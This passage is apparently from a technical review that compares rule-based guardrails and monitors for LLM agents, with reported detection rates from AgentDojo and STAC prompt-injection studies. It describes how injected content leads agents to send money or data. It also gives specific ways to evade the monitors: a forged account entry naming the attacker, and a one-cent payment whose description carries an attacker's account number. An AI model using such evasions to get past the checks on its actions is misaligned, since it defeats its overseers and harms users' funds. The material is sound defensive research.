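A narrower version of the claim is correct, because the language has no documented way to express "B without an earlier A", as the "no email without asking" policy showed. Kamath and colleagues tested a shop policy of the same form, which requires the agent to identify the customer before it opens an order. An agent protected by DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a language model to apply written policies, opened the order immediately.

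### Writing and maintaining the rules

Published criticism of how much effort the rules require is hard to find. Invariant Labs concedes that guardrailing agents "can be a complex undertaking", and offers a long guide with many examples to copy.

Language models could take over some of the writing. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, tested this for their own rule language, which is also called AgentSpec. They gave OpenAI's o1 model a description of each agent, three sample rules and, for two of the three kinds of agent, some examples of dangerous behaviour. The results were mixed:

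| Agent | Rules written by o1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| runs program code | 25 | stopped 87.26% of the risky code |
| controls a robot in a household | 10 | precision 95.56%, recall 70.96% |
| drives a car | 6 | prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

For the robot, nearly all the alarms were correct, but the rules missed about 29% of the hazards. Such rules would be a useful first draft, but a person would need to correct them before they could serve as a policy. No comparable test of Invariant's language seems to exist. Its resemblance to Python might make it easy for a model to use, or might cause the model to make mistakes.

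Rules also need updating when tools change, since a rule about send_email stops working if the developer renames the tool. Invariant Labs says a team can deploy a corrected rule within seconds, but somebody still has to notice that the old one no longer matches anything. The company recommended Explorer for finding new behaviour and acknowledged that reviewing traces by hand is "tedious and error-prone". Hosted Explorer has reportedly closed, so LocalPolicy users have to organise both the trace reviews and the rule updates themselves.

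A rule based on tool names can easily go wrong, as Kekatos and colleagues found. To find approvals in recorded traces, they searched tool names for words such as "ack", short for "acknowledge". Because "slack" contains "ack", 595 calls to invite_user_to_slack and remove_user_from_slack counted as approvals and suppressed later alarms. After they corrected this and a similar mistake with names that contain "transaction", the share of successful attacks that their rules flagged rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. They found the errors because they were checking their results closely, which a busy development team may not do.

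Explorer's Log setting let a team count false alarms before blocking anything. Neither Invariant Labs nor any independent party has published such a count.

### No test of Invariant's rules

No published paper appears to have tested Invariant's rules on a benchmark or against a competing system. Researchers who needed a rule-based system for comparison have chosen others. Kamath and colleagues, for example, compared their own system, Agent-C, with AgentSpec and DynaGuard. They measured how often agents using freely downloadable models followed a company's policies on tool use. The agents complied in 37.79% of cases without guardrails, 73.8% with DynaGuard, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

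The gap is surprising because Invariant Labs' founders helped create a suitable benchmark, AgentDojo. Balunović, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Tramèr are four of its six authors. AgentDojo tests agents on tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. Some tasks include an indirect prompt injection, and AgentDojo records whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task. Its published data contain about 36,700 runs.

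### The nearest evidence

Kekatos and colleagues used those recordings to test similar rules. They took 6,899 runs of OpenAI's GPT-4o without any defence and dropped 96 that had no tool calls. Of the remaining runs, 123 were harmless and 6,680 contained an attack, which succeeded in 1,931 of them. They also used STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that combine ordinary-looking tool calls into a harmful sequence.

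They wrote their rules as formulas in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happened earlier and later, and checked them with an existing program called MonPoly. Five general rules required an earlier approval for risky actions:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing the settings of a device or system.

At least one of these rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks. In AgentDojo, the first alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. In both cases, a program that checks calls before they run would have the alarm in time to block the harmful call.

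The rules also flagged 36 of the 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. If one run in 100 contained an attack that would succeed, the rules would flag about 70 attacks and 2,900 harmless runs in every 10,000, so only about one alarm in 42 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the rules to select runs for a person to review, not to block actions.

The false alarms occur mainly because AgentDojo's agents never ask for approval. Each run has only one user message, at the start, so the user can't approve anything later. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore flags every payment, as a simple list of tool names would.

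Two more specific rules did use the earlier part of the trace. One flags a payment only if the payee has not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. In the notation of the logic, where ◆ means "at some earlier point", the pattern is:

transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(p)

The other rule does the same for email recipients who are missing from earlier directory entries. Both reduced false alarms and missed a few more attacks:

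| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| banking: any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| banking: payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| office work: any data sent out without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| office work: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The improvement on harmless banking runs is a difference of five runs out of only 25. But Kekatos and colleagues also found an improvement when they combined runs from many models. The payee rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless banking runs and added none.

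### What this means for Invariant's language

Kekatos and colleagues ran only their own formulas, on recordings, so the study does not test Invariant's engine. In a live system, an agent might respond to a blocked call by trying something else, and a flagged run might still have ended well. The results suggest that which attacks are flagged depends heavily on the rules. On STAC, the researchers' own checker, MonPoly, a formally verified version of MonPoly and an independent program called DejaVu all flagged the same 347 attacks. The other 136 ended in actions that none of the five rules covered, such as changes to a calendar.

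The better rules in the study are also difficult to write in Invariant's language, because they depend on the absence of an earlier event. A developer might try this:

```
raise "payment to an unknown payee" if:
    (history: ToolOutput) -> (pay: ToolCall)
    history is tool:get_transactions
    pay is tool:send_money
    not (pay.function.arguments.recipient in history.content)
```

The rule works if the agent has looked up the account history exactly once. If the agent has looked it up twice and only one result contains the payee, the rule flags a legitimate payment, because the program tries both results and matches on the one without the payee. If the agent has never looked up the history, the rule never matches, and the agent can send money to anyone.

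Invariant's syntax has an advantage in another respect. Kekatos and colleagues tried to bypass their payee rule by adding one line to the trace that looked like an account entry and named the attacker. This removed the alarm in 94.0% of the flagged banking runs, and the same trick worked in 99.0% of the flagged office runs. When the rules accepted names only from the result of a lookup the agent had made, the trick never worked, and the rules still caught the same attacks. Invariant's condition `history is tool:get_transactions` imposes a similar restriction if the trace contains the identifiers that link outputs to calls. However, the rule above searches the whole output, so an attacker could send the user one cent with an account number in the payment's description, and the rule would treat that account as known.

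Researchers could test Invariant's rules with the same method at little cost, because the recordings are public, LocalPolicy checks stored traces, and rules without model-based detectors need no model calls. Testing rules about user approval would require different data. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining AgentDojo's attacks with the format of τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the user and the agent exchange several messages. In 52.5% of τ-bench's 1,980 recorded runs, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything.

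### AgentSpec, Progent and Agent-C

Three research systems also apply rules to tool calls: AgentSpec, Agent-C and Progent, a system for limiting an agent's privileges. They differ from Invariant's language in what a rule can refer to and what it can require:

| System | Earlier events | State of the tools | Required actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | yes, but not the absence of an event | only from the trace or a parameter | mostly no |
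| AgentSpec | yes, through functions in Python | the state as the agent perceives it | can run an action or ask the user |
| Progent | partly, with extra code | unclear | unclear |
| Agent-C | yes, including absence | yes, by querying the tools | can require an earlier call |

An AgentSpec rule names an event, a list of conditions and a response. For the email assistant, a rule could be:

```
rule @ask_before_outside_email
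trigger send_email
check
    !is_company_address
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

AgentSpec has no equivalent of the arrow. However, `is_company_address` is a function that the developer writes in Python, and AgentSpec can pass it the user's request and the record of the run so far. Such a function can test anything about the past, including whether the agent has failed to ask a question. But someone who reads only the rule can't tell what the function does. Kekatos and colleagues describe both AgentSpec and Progent as languages for rules about the current call. That description is too narrow for AgentSpec, and they acknowledge elsewhere that some of its rules use history. In their comparison, Progent can take earlier events into account only partly or with custom code. Their short description doesn't cover Progent's access to tool state or its treatment of required actions.

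Tool state matters when the trace doesn't contain the relevant fact. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, a shop gives refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card, and a customer who paid by credit card asks for a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund even though its instructions contained the policy. Agent-C looked up the original payment method in the shop's system and blocked the refund.

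AgentSpec can respond to changes in state, for example when a self-driving car detects another vehicle within ten metres. Kamath and colleagues object that such systems can't express conditions on the tools' state. The two accounts are compatible because AgentSpec's rules use the state the agent has perceived, while Agent-C queries the tool directly.

The systems differ most clearly in how they handle required actions. An Invariant rule can report an error, and the surrounding software then has to decide what to do. An AgentSpec rule can run a chosen action itself, and it can trigger when the agent is about to finish. Wang and colleagues don't use the email-logging example, but their language should allow a rule that runs log_email at the end of a task if a Python function finds an unlogged email. Agent-C instead has the model replace a premature call. With models that a developer can run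 directly, it can correct a single argument while the model is still writing the call. With commercial models, it has to request the whole call again because the providers don't expose the probabilities needed to correct a single argument.
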